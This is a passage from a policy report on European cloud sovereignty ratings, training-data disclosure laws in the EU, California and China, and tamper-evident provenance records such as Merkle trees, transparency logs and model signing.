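The supply-chain criteria in the guidance cover the "geographic source of key physical parts", the countries where the hardware is made or assembled, and the "jurisdiction and provenance of embedded code controlling hardware". They also cover the origin of the software, the degree of reliance on non-EU vendors, and "visibility into the entire supplier and sub-supplier chain, including audit rights".

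For data and AI, assessors check that "only the customer, not the provider, has effective control over cryptographic access". They look for records of who opened the data and when, verifiable deletion, and storage and processing only in European jurisdictions. They also consider how far AI models and data pipelines are "developed, trained, hosted, and governed under EU control".

### The tender of April 2026

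The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) announced four winners of a contract worth up to 180 million euros over six years. The contract required at least SEAL-2, and three winners reached SEAL-3: the German company STACKIT, the French company Scaleway, and a group led by Luxembourg's Post Telecom that includes the French companies OVHcloud and CleverCloud.

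The fourth, a group led by the Belgian company Proximus, reached SEAL-2. It uses services from S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud. According to The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026), Thales has the controlling stake. EU companies operate the service, but the underlying technology is Google's.

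None of the winners reached SEAL-4, which the Commission says requires a full EU supply chain "from chips to software". According to the guidance, this level is not currently useful because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware.

### How a provider reaches SEAL-3 with foreign chips

Scaleway rents out Nvidia GPUs, which is compatible with SEAL-3 because the guidance's supply-chain requirements for that level concern services. EU companies must design most of the services, deploy them locally and use no subcontractors for critical ones. Only SEAL-4 bans dependence on non-EU suppliers.

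A subcontractor helps deliver the service, while a supplier only provides products such as hardware or software and perhaps technical support. Nvidia would normally count as a supplier, so the rule on subcontractors does not exclude it. Using foreign chips lowers the provider's score but does not necessarily lower its level.

There is a reasonable case for treating chips more leniently than cloud software. An installed GPU keeps working if its maker stops selling to Europe, whereas a cloud platform may need constant updates from the company that wrote it. But the Commission's announcement overstated the case by describing SEAL-3 services as immune to supply-chain disruption from outside the EU. A provider that lost access to Nvidia could finish a training run of a few weeks, but it could not buy more GPUs and would eventually run out of replacements.

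The legal requirements for SEAL-3 are also hard to meet with American chips. They include "no exposure of Member States to export control measures", yet US export law can still apply to a chip after it is sold. A SEAL-3 rating is evidence that Europeans design and run the service, but a developer would need to check the chips separately.

### Objections to the ratings

CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers, objected before the award that legal jurisdiction counts for only 10% of the score. It feared that large non-EU companies could make up for weak legal protection with points on other criteria. The European Commission had explained the low weight by citing legal and security safeguards elsewhere in the procurement. The minimum level also limits the problem, because good results in other objectives cannot raise a failing legal result to SEAL-2. Above that minimum, however,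 CISPE's objection is valid, because complete protection from foreign law gives a bidder only a small advantage over partial protection.

EuroStack (2025), an initiative that promotes European digital infrastructure, called the SEAL levels "high-level and vague". The 2026 guidance partly addresses this with requirements for each objective and a calculator that links possible answers to levels. Evaluators still make the final judgement, so two public buyers could rate the same provider differently.

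Critics also object to the use of Google's technology in a "sovereign" contract. The European Commission replied that foreign technology can meet the minimum "when operated within a strict and appropriate framework". Under the guidance, a SEAL-2 service must be able to continue if it loses access to the underlying technology, but it may lose updates and security patches. A training run could probably finish in those conditions, but they would cause much more trouble for a tax office that needs the service for years.

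Another weakness of the ratings is that assessors rely on bidders' answers, supporting documents and public information. The European Commission acknowledges that checking these self-declarations takes considerable effort, and it wants more standard questions and evidence. It also suggests relaxing SEAL-4, at least temporarily, to distinguish better between providers, for example by their exposure to hostile takeovers. That would make the top level usable, but the label "full digital sovereignty" would then be misleading for a provider that still needs foreign chips.

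### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission's framework is voluntary for other buyers. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would create a separate legal scheme with four "Union assurance levels". At every level, the provider would have to have an establishment in the EU and generally keep its infrastructure and customers' data there. The annex sets out the other criteria, which are summarised below.

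| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Staff and support | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, unless its home country demands early reports of software flaws | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | Must meet current cybersecurity standards |
| 2 | Allowed, if the provider can prevent foreign access and disruption | In the EU | Full software bill of materials, and source-code audits of security-relevant foreign components |
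| 3 | Forbidden, unless the Commission has approved the country | EU citizens, with support staff resident in the EU | As at level 2 |
| 4 | Forbidden | As at level 3 | No foreign control over the development of components |

The condition on software flaws would affect Chinese-controlled providers, because since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government. For level 3, the Commission could approve only countries that cannot force a provider to interrupt its service or apply foreign sanctions, among other conditions. The United States would probably fail that test.

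Unlike the SEAL framework, the proposal sets no requirements for chips at any level. Under its annex, hardware "is outside of the scope". A provider that uses Nvidia GPUs could therefore reach level 4 but not SEAL-4. S3NS might also do better under the Act than the Proximus group did in the tender. Level 3 permits foreign software after source-code audits, so Google's technology would not by itself rule S3NS out, as long as Google doesn't control the company. Level 4 would be much harder because Google develops the software.

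EU institutions and public bodies would have to use cloud services rated at least level 1. National governments would assess which public activities help preserve public order, in areas such as defence, policing, energy and health, and assign those activities level 2, 3 or 4. They would do this within a year of the Act's entry into force and repeat it at least every two years. A buyer could make an exception if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender had recently failed, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Private companies in critical sectors could make similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later require some to do so. A commercial developer such as the French firm would not have to use a rated cloud.

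Providers would assess themselves for level 1. For the higher levels, they would hire independent auditors to examine ownership records, payrolls, access logs and technical tests. The auditors could not accept fees that depend on the result and would review their findings every year. The provider's national authority would then have 60 days to assess the evidence, and authorities in other member states would have another 60 days to object. These records and tests are stronger evidence than a bidder's own answers, but auditors would still have to trust that nobody had altered the access logs.

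The European Commission's proposal was still going through the EU's legislative process on 18 November 2026, when the European Parliament's research service last updated its briefing. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that lawmakers were pressing that month for less dependence on foreign cloud providers. The proposed Act would apply a year after it enters into force, so public bodies would have no duties under it before the end of 2027.

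Opponents of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act disagree about whether it goes too far or not far enough. Several organisations, most of them from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that it would probably preserve the status quo, because it treats dependence as an information-security risk instead of using public spending to build up European alternatives. The law firm Covington warns on its blog, Inside Global Tech, that governments may assign different levels to the same activity and public bodies may delay moving to the cloud while they wait for the assessments.

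### What the criteria mean for a training run

Both schemes mainly rate services that run for years. Help desk staffing, prompt breach reporting and patching matter less to a developer that needs several hundred servers for two months. Ease of switching providers matters for both long-running services and training runs, but a training run can move only if the developer has a full checkpoint and the new provider has suitable chips.

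Several of the Commission's criteria are relevant to training. Control of the encryption keys affects who can read the datasets and checkpoints, and the origin of firmware affects how far a verifier can trust the machine's reports about itself. The Commission's technology objective also covers Europe's independence in high-performance computing, including processors and accelerators. But a rating describes the provider rather than a particular run, so it would not change if a developer trained on pirated books in a SEAL-4 cloud or started from a foreign model's weights.

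The proposed Act comes somewhat closer to addressing custody of training data. At levels 2 to 4, it would bar anyone from using data generated through the service to train AI systems that foreign countries or companies operate. Auditors should look for documents listing a model's training sources and for lineage records showing what each piece of data "has been used for". These records would help a public body check that a provider had not trained a model on the body's files, but a verifier could not use them to learn what data the provider's customers had used to train their own models.

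The same criterion forbids transferring the generated data outside the EU "in any case". Read literally, this might stop a public body that trained a model on such a service from publishing the weights on an American website. The drafters probably meant usage records, but the wording should be clearer before anyone applies it to training.

### France's SecNumCloud

France already has a stricter national test of ownership. Since 2022, SecNumCloud, a security qualification from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, has required a provider to be headquartered in the EU and to store and process customers' data there. A single non-EU company may own no more than 24% of the provider, and all non-EU companies together no more than 39%. French policy directs ministries to use qualified services, or equivalents, for particularly sensitive data.

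SecNumCloud has no sovereignty score, so a strong result in one area cannot make up for a failure in another. This makes it easier to interpret than a percentage, but buyers cannot use it to rank two qualified providers. ANSSI does not require European technology. S3NS qualified in December 2025 with a service that uses Google's software, four months before the Proximus group received SEAL-2. The two results are compatible because SecNumCloud tests security, ownership and operation, while the Commission's framework also covers who designed the technology.

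### The cost of a full national supply chain

A government that wanted to remove the remaining foreign dependencies would need its own chip designers, factories, memory makers, packaging plants and equipment suppliers. These businesses have enormous fixed costs. An advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of euros and has to run near capacity to pay for itself, but few countries buy enough advanced chips to keep one running at that level. If every country duplicated every stage, many factories would run far below capacity and chips would be much more expensive.

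Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2021 that self-sufficient supply chains in each major region would require at least $1 trillion in extra investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. The association's members profit from global trade, so they have a reason to emphasise the expense. But the estimate was for whole regions, and a single country would have a smaller market over which to spread the cost.

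Europe's recent experience suggests that subsidies alone don't solve the problem. Intel cancelled a planned 30-billion-euro factory in Magdeburg in 2025, although Germany had promised about 10 billion euros in support. The European Court of Auditors reported the same year that the EU's share of the global chip market was on course to reach 11.7% by 2030, against a target of 20%. Even ASML, which gives Europe its strongest position in the industry, uses American light sources in its most advanced machines.

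Requiring European chips now would also conflict with the Commission's aim of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity by 2030. Under the proposed Act, buyers of innovative cloud and AI services would instead have to consider a bidder's contribution to the European industry, including its use of European hardware, but this could not decide the contract. Inside Global Tech notes a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120 for this contribution.

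The case for paying more is that market prices leave out the cost of being cut off. A government might sensibly pay for some domestic production as insurance, especially for defence. For most training, however, spare GPUs, several foreign suppliers and European control of the software would probably buy more security for the money. A national supply chain would also have risks, since a fire or power failure at the only domestic factory could stop supplies just as a foreign government could.

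## What must be recorded about training data, and who requires it?

Sovereignty ratings leave out the training data, so outsiders must rely on the records of the developer and its suppliers. Courts and commodity traders have relied on custody records for much longer than AI regulators. A court usually needs information about one particular item, while a trader may only need the quantities to add up. The laws on training data mostly require only a general description.

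### Custody in court

A party that offers an item as evidence in a US court has to show that it is what they say it is. For a seized laptop, the police keep a form that lists everyone who held it and when. If the form has a gap, the other side can argue that someone tampered with the laptop, though the court may still admit the laptop as evidence.

Hashes make this easier for digital files. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* describes two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence that took effect in December 2017. Rule 902(14) lets a party authenticate copied data with a written certificate instead of a live witness. A qualified person hashes the original and the copy, then certifies that the two values match. *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)* points out that the person could also certify that the values differ and the copy is therefore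 altered. Rule 902(13) does the same for records that a computer system generates, such as server logs, if the certificate shows that the system produces accurate results. Under both rules, the party must notify the other side so that it can object.

According to JD Supra's *Strategic Implications of Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, these rules deal only with authenticity. Suppose an author sues a developer, and the developer hands over a disk containing its 2024 training set. A matching hash would show that the disk holds the files the developer hashed in 2024, but the author could still argue that the developer also trained on other files, or that a book labelled as licensed came from a pirate site.

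### Custody in trade

Traders in timber, cocoa and fish often mix goods from many suppliers, so they have several models of custody. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2020), also known as ISO 22095, defines five, which BSI (2020), the British standards body, lists from strongest to weakest. For cocoa from certified farms, they work roughly as follows:

- Identity preserved: beans from one farm stay separate all the way to the buyer.
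- Segregated: beans from different certified farms may mix, but not with uncertified beans.
- Controlled blending: certified and uncertified beans mix in a known proportion.
- Mass balance: the beans mix freely, and the company makes sure that it doesn't sell more certified cocoa than it bought.
- Book and claim: the certificates trade separately from the cocoa, so a buyer of certificates may receive no certified beans at all.

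The weaker models exist because separation can be very expensive. iTeh Standards' *Chain of custody* cites electricity grids as an example where separation is impractical.

ISO wrote these models for physical goods, but by analogy they help show what different records of training data could prove. A developer that keeps each publisher's files separate, and logs which files supply each training batch, could tell whether it trained on a particular book. One that pools all its licensed text might be able to show that all of it was licensed, but not which publisher a sentence came from. A developer that records only totals could support a claim that at most 10% of its text came from other AI models, but could not find 250 poisoned documents. Under a data version of book and claim, a developer might pay authors through a licensing fund while training on entirely different text.

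Filtering makes even the totals hard to record because it removes more text from some sources than from others. Suppose a developer collects 4 trillion tokens of licensed text and 6 trillion from web crawls, so 40% is licensed. Its quality filter keeps 90% of the licensed text and 20% of the crawled text, which leaves 3.6 trillion and 1.2 trillion tokens, so the dataset is now 75% licensed. The share changes again if the developer trains on some sources twice. A percentage therefore means little unless the developer also records the step at which it was measured.

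Deduplication can leave gaps in the record. The same news article might appear in a licensed archive and on 40 websites in a crawl, and the developer would normally keep one copy. If it keeps only that copy's history, the record may show the licensed article but omit the 40 unlicensed downloads. Those downloads could matter in court, as pirated copies did in the Anthropic case, so the developer should keep a record of the origin of every copy it discards.

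### The fields and the formats

A useful record of a dataset needs at least the following:

- the source, including the exact version of a public dataset and a hash of the files received
- the date and method of collection, such as the crawler's name and whether it obeyed robots.txt
- the licence or other legal basis, with a copy of the agreement
- each transformation, with the script's version and hashes of the data before and after
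- the person responsible at each stage
- the dataset's version, and the training runs that used it

Some of these are impossible to recover later, as the Apertus 1.5 team found with its missing page addresses.

Several groups have published formats for such records. SPDX and CycloneDX started as formats for software bills of materials and later added datasets. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, describes datasets so that machine-learning software can load them directly. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote its standards for businesses that share or buy data.

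Suppose the French firm from the earlier example licenses 20,000 discussion threads from a gardening forum. It collects them with its own crawler in March 2026, removes users' names and 2,600 duplicate threads, and stores the result as version 1.2. The formats would record this as follows.

| Fact | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 | Croissant 1.0 | Data and Trust Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence from the forum | Declared licence, and the licence a checker concluded applies | Licence field | Licence field | Licence field, and location of consent documents |
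| Crawled in March 2026 | Free text on collection | General description | Collection method and dates, in an extension | Collection method and dates |
| Names and duplicates removed | Free text on processing, and anonymisation method | Notes on ancestry and changes | Free text on processing, in an extension | Privacy techniques, and link to the source's record |
| Who is responsible | Originator and supplier | Owner, steward and custodian | Creator and publisher | Issuer |
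| Version 1.2 | Version and hashes | Version and hashes | Version, and a hash for each file | Issue dates and identifier |

Croissant is probably the most useful for an engineer who has to reload the exact files. A lawyer would get more from the Data and Trust Alliance's fields, which also cover the countries where a company stores and processes the data. SPDX's two licence fields are useful because a supplier's label may be wrong. But many of the most important fields are optional or accept free text. The firm could write "cleaned" under processing and produce a valid file without recording which 2,600 threads it removed or why.

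### Licence labels in public datasets

In an audit that began in 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. It found that popular hosting sites omitted more than 70% of licences and that their licence labels had error rates above 50%.

A later audit covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. This can happen when a researcher collects material from a site that forbids commercial use and publishes the collection under a permissive licence. A developer who reads only the collection's licence will miss the site's restriction.

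Permissions also change over time. In 2024 the initiative examined 14,000 web domains that supply major training datasets. It found that within a year, site owners had used robots.txt to close off about 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used dataset, and about 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. A developer that collected a page while its owner allowed crawling would need a dated record to show this.

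### What the law requires

The EU, California and China all require some documentation of training data, but they differ on who gets to see it.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Official template, with large public datasets and the most-scraped domains by name | High-level summary on 12 topics | Records for each kind of source, and tests of samples |
| Who can inspect | Anyone can read the summary, and the EU's AI Office can request more | Anyone can read the summary | The regulator |
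| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | None in the law itself, but state unfair-competition law may apply | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and fines under other laws |
| Start | August 2025 for new models, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | National standard since November 2025 |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, including free ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must include. Developers report the size of their text data as one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. They must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.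 For data they scraped themselves, they must give the crawler's name and the dates of collection, and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The requirements for other sources are looser. A developer has to disclose that it licensed text but not from whom, and it does not have to give the proportions of its data mixture. The domain list covers only the developer's own scraping, so a developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl would not have to name a single website. The section on synthetic data is broader. It covers models that gave feedback during training as well as those that wrote text, so it should include the judge models described earlier, which can pass on traits without writing anything.

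The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether the developer used a particular work. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish the completed template. If they can't recover some of the training data's history despite their best efforts, they may leave a gap and explain it.

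California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems released to the public since 2022 to provide a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, when the developer collected and first used them, and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information (full text in Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). An earlier draft would have required a description of each dataset, but legislators replaced this with the summary, according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup.

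Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law names no enforcer or penalty. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative analysis identified the state's unfair-competition law as a likely way to enforce the law, and that the state Justice Department has requested money for enforcement.

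China's rules are more detailed but require less public disclosure. Under measures from 2023, regulators can require a developer to explain the source, size and type of its training data. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 builds on requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. Under the 2024 requirements, a developer must have a licence for open data, collection records for data it gathered itself, a contract for purchased data, and proof of permission for users' data. If more than 5% of a source's content is illegal or harmful, the developer must not use it.

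Before launch, reviewers also read at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks a further sample of at least 10%, with a pass rate of at least 98%. These tests would catch a widespread problem but not a targeted one. If an attacker hid 250 poisoned documents among a billion, the human reviewers' sample would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. The software's sample would include about 25, but the software checks for prohibited content, which a poisoned document may not contain.

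### How developers have complied

Most developers were slow to publish the summaries of training content that the EU requires. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began.

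Publication then sped up. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, counted 39 summaries on 7 August. By early December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

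The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using 242 measures. One summary from Pleias, a small French developer, received A+ for both, and Apertus 1.5 received B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above C+ on either. The lab chose its own measures and wants fuller disclosure, so a low grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law. Some of the 46 "missing" summaries may not be needed, because one summary can cover several related models.

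OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has some visible gaps. It lists categories such as "legal and government resources" where the template requires domain names. It names Common Crawl but not which of the archive's many crawls OpenAI used, so readers cannot look up the pages. The template offers a yes or no on commercial licences, but OpenAI ticked a third box, "Other", and described broad partnerships.

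The summary also dates the crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the start of the company's data collection at about 2018. Both dates could be right if OpenAI obtained older crawls from someone else, but neither document explains the difference.

OpenAI's California page covers all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs and names no dataset. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) addresses the topics required by law one at a time, but describes its sources only as public, licensed and proprietary data. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) predicts that other developers will model their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so short general statements may become normal.

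There is less evidence from China, where the internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025 but does not publish their data records. In April 2025, the regulator began a campaign against poor management of training data, among other problems, which suggests that compliance was uneven.

Disclosure may have worsened overall before the EU began enforcement. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of large developers, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the questions also changed. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

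### Why developers withhold detail

xAI made the fullest public case for secrecy when it sued California over its training data law in December 2025. The company called its datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that developers spend a great deal to find good data and that even a partial list would help rivals copy them. It also said the law is too vague, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and takes property without compensation.

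California replied that the summaries are ordinary product information that helps consumers choose, and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that the public needs to know more about systems that shape what people read online. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects that xAI claims secrecy over material it took from other people.

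In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. Loring (2026) stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not met the high standard for emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

Developers have a much stronger case for keeping some details secret than others. A competitor could learn a lot from the exact mixture of sources and the filtering rules, which neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish. The names of scraped websites are less sensitive, since each site's owner can often see the crawler in the server logs. But a full list of those sites would help copyright owners decide whom to sue, so a developer has a reason to withhold it even if rivals would learn nothing.

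OpenAI has also opposed a proposal to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI's representative pointed instead to the company's agreements with news organisations. Those agreements do little for authors who have no agreement with OpenAI. The European Commission recommends a voluntary compromise in which developers answer questions about particular websites on request. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* argues that the Commission weakened the template by accepting broad size ranges instead of exact figures.

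### When the first entry is false

An engineer at the French firm could get the gardening threads from a pirated archive but record them as "licensed from the forum, March 2026". The firm could then hash the files, sign the record, store it in a public log, and perhaps even prove that the model was trained on exactly those files. Each step would help to show that nobody had changed the entry since the engineer typed it, but the entry would still be false.

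Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, propose a system that ties a proof of the training computation to a fixed list of sources, licences and processing steps. They accept that verifying the training is "hollow" without credible claims about the data. Even an honest engineer who copies a licence label from a hosting site has a good chance of recording a mistake, given the error rates that the Data Provenance Initiative found.

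Legal checks are unlikely to expose such an entry. The AI Office doesn't examine individual works, California requires only a summary, and China's sample tests cover what a text contains rather than where it came from. A US lawsuit can uncover more, because the court can order a developer to hand over emails and download logs, but someone must first have grounds to sue.

The best protection against false records is evidence created at the time of collection by someone outside the developer, preferably someone whom a false record would harm. For example, the owner of a forum that supplies training data could sign a hash of the files it delivered, and its server logs would show when the developer's crawler visited. For public web pages, a verifier could compare the developer's copy with an independent archive from the same month. But these checks only trace the data back to the supplier, not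 to its original source. A forum's owner could honestly sign for every thread without knowing that a user had copied half a book into them.

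## How can records be kept so that later changes show?

A developer that holds the only copy of its records can rewrite both the records and their hashes, for example after an author sues over a book. For outsiders to detect this, the developer has to give them a value at the time of training that they can later check against the files. A single 32-byte hash is enough, even for many terabytes of data.

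### From 10 terabytes to 32 bytes

Suppose the French firm has 10 terabytes of text split into 2²⁰ shards (1,048,576 files of about 9.5 megabytes each). It first hashes every file with SHA-256. The firm could then hash the list of hashes and publish the result, but anyone who wanted to check a single file would need the entire 34-megabyte list.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The firm hashes the file hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains, called the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses two formulas, in which || means joining strings of bytes:

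leaf = SHA-256(0x00 || file)

node = SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)

Changing one letter in a file changes its leaf and every node above it, including the root. The IETF gives leaves and nodes different first bytes so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as a file.

To prove that a shard belongs to the dataset, the firm sends the shard and the neighbouring hash at each of the tree's 20 levels. The verifier hashes the shard, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again and continues to the top. If the final value equals the published root, the shard was in the dataset. The hashes in this inclusion proof take up

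20 × 32 = 640 bytes

and the verifier doesn't need to see any other shard. The firm could also make every document a leaf. For a billion documents of 10 kilobytes each, a proof would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, and the whole tree would take about 64 gigabytes, less than 1% of the size of the data. That seems a small price for being able to check a single document.

An inclusion proof can't show that a book is absent. To show that, the firm would have to sort the leaves by hash and prove that the two leaves on either side of where the book's hash would fall are adjacent. Even then, the proof rules out only exact copies of the book.

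### Signing, dating and publishing the root

The firm signs the root. It could still backdate the signature, so it also sends the root to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The timestamp shows that the root existed by then, though the data could be much older.

The firm could still sign several roots and later show only the most convenient one. A transparency log makes this harder because it is a public list that its operator can only add to. The operator arranges the entries in its own Merkle tree and gives the firm a receipt containing an inclusion proof for the firm's entry.

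The operator signs a new root as the log grows, and a consistency proof shows that the new tree extends the old one. Suppose a log had four entries and now has eight. The old root covers the left half of the new tree, so the operator only has to supply the hash that covers the right half. The verifier then checks that

new root = SHA-256(0x01 || old root || hash covering entries 5 to 8)

If someone had altered one of the first four entries, the two sides would differ.

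Web browsers already rely on logs like this for the certificates that identify websites. In 2015, Google learned from these logs that Symantec, a security company, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. The logs did not prevent this, and Google found out only because it was checking them. Someone, such as a publisher or a regulator, would likewise need to check the entries about training data.

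### One log with two histories

A consistency proof compares versions of the log that the same person has seen, so a dishonest operator could keep two trees and show them to different people. A regulator might see a tree in which the firm registered dataset A, while a customer sees one in which it registered dataset B. Both would receive valid proofs, and they would discover the deception only if they compared roots. This is known as a split view or equivocation.

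Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an organisation, independent of the operator, that stores the last root it saw from a log and signs the next root only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The specification *tlog cosignature* describes how a user can require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before trusting an inclusion proof.

One witness's signature is weak evidence that everyone sees the same log. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), a project that develops logs, pointed out that the signature shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness. Another contributor noted that if a log's users and the people monitoring it trust entirely different witnesses, the operator could show each group a different version of the log.

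Shared witnesses can prevent an operator from maintaining a split view, in which different people see different roots. If everyone requires signatures from q of the same n witnesses, any two accepted roots have at least 2q − n signers in common. With 7 signatures required out of 10, at least 4 witnesses would have to sign both roots, so a split view would require at least 4 dishonest or compromised witnesses. For training records, the witnesses should have opposing interests. A group that included a publishers' association, a university and a rival developer would be much more convincing than ten of the developer's business partners.

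### Linking each step to the one before

The root of the raw data doesn't cover what the firm did to it afterwards. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend treating each transformed version as a separate dataset, with its own provenance document that links to the original. For the 20,000 gardening threads from the previous section, the chain might look like this.

| Record | Inputs | Code and settings | Output |
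|---|---|---|---|
| A. Collection | Forum's address and licence | Crawler version | Root of 20,000 raw threads |
| B. Filtering | Hash of record A | Scripts that remove names and duplicates | Root of 17,400 threads |
| C. Tokenising | Hash of record B | Tokeniser and its vocabulary | Root of the token files |
| D. Batching | Hash of record C, and of the matching records for other datasets | Mixing rules and random seed | Root of the batches in training order |

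The firm signs and logs each record. Someone who later altered record A would also have to alter B, C and D, and the new versions would not match the log. A verifier with access to the data can also rerun the scripts to check whether they produce the same root. This works for tokenising, which gives the same result every time, but may fail for a filter that uses a language model.

The firm also needs a reliable way to record the inputs. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three approaches. Engineers can add logging to the software that reads and writes data, but some jobs will bypass it. They can search the storage system's access logs, which cover everything but are hard to match to particular models. The best option is to run each job in a sandbox that blocks any file not on a declared list and records every file the job reads. Such a record could have shown early on that the first run of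 Apertus 1.5 never read its mathematics and code subsets. But a sandbox helps only if the firm makes every team use it.

### Tools that developers can use now

Most of these tools come from ordinary software development. in-toto is a widely used format for signed records of each step. An in-toto statement lists files with their hashes and attaches claims about them. The project owner can also specify who must carry out each step and the order of the steps, so that a verifier can detect a missing one.

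Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which grew out of Google's internal controls, grades the systems that produce such records. At Build Level 2, a hosted platform builds the software and signs the record. At Level 3, the platform must also isolate jobs from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key. Version 1.2 added a separate track for how people review and approve source code. Chaudhuri and colleagues found the higher levels particularly hard to reach for AI models because training is long, resource-intensive and difficult to isolate.

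Sigstore is a free signing service. A developer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and signs the file. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log called Rekor. According to its release notes, version 2 of Rekor came out in October 2025 and gained support for witnesses a month later. Nvidia's *Rekor v2 signing* explains that the new version starts a fresh log each year and archives the old one. Entries in the new version no longer include a timestamp, so anyone who needs to prove a date has to get a timestamp separately.

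OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, adapts these methods to models. The developer signs a list of hashes, one for each file in the model, so users can check only the files they need. Developers can sign with Sigstore, conventional certificates or plain keys. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs each model automatically during upload.

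A signature made at upload shows which account supplied the file, but not whether it is the file that training produced. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. If an insider swapped the weights in between, the two signed hashes would differ.

CoSAI recommends OMS and sets out three levels of maturity. The first is a signature on the finished model, which is what Nvidia and the Kaggle prototype provide. At the second, signatures also link the model to the datasets and earlier models it came from. The third adds detailed claims about how the developer made the model, in a form that a customer's software can check. A customer that wants to know about training data needs at least the second level, so the word "signed" on a model page is not enough.

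The IETF's standard for logging such claims, Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), is newer. The IETF published the architecture in June 2026, while the companion document on how programs should communicate with a log was still awaiting final editing. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a log that accepts signed statements of any kind, including bills of materials and audit reports. The log must include the operator's rules for accepting entries, so auditors can check that the operator applied them consistently. Anyone who trusts the log's key can verify a receipt offline.

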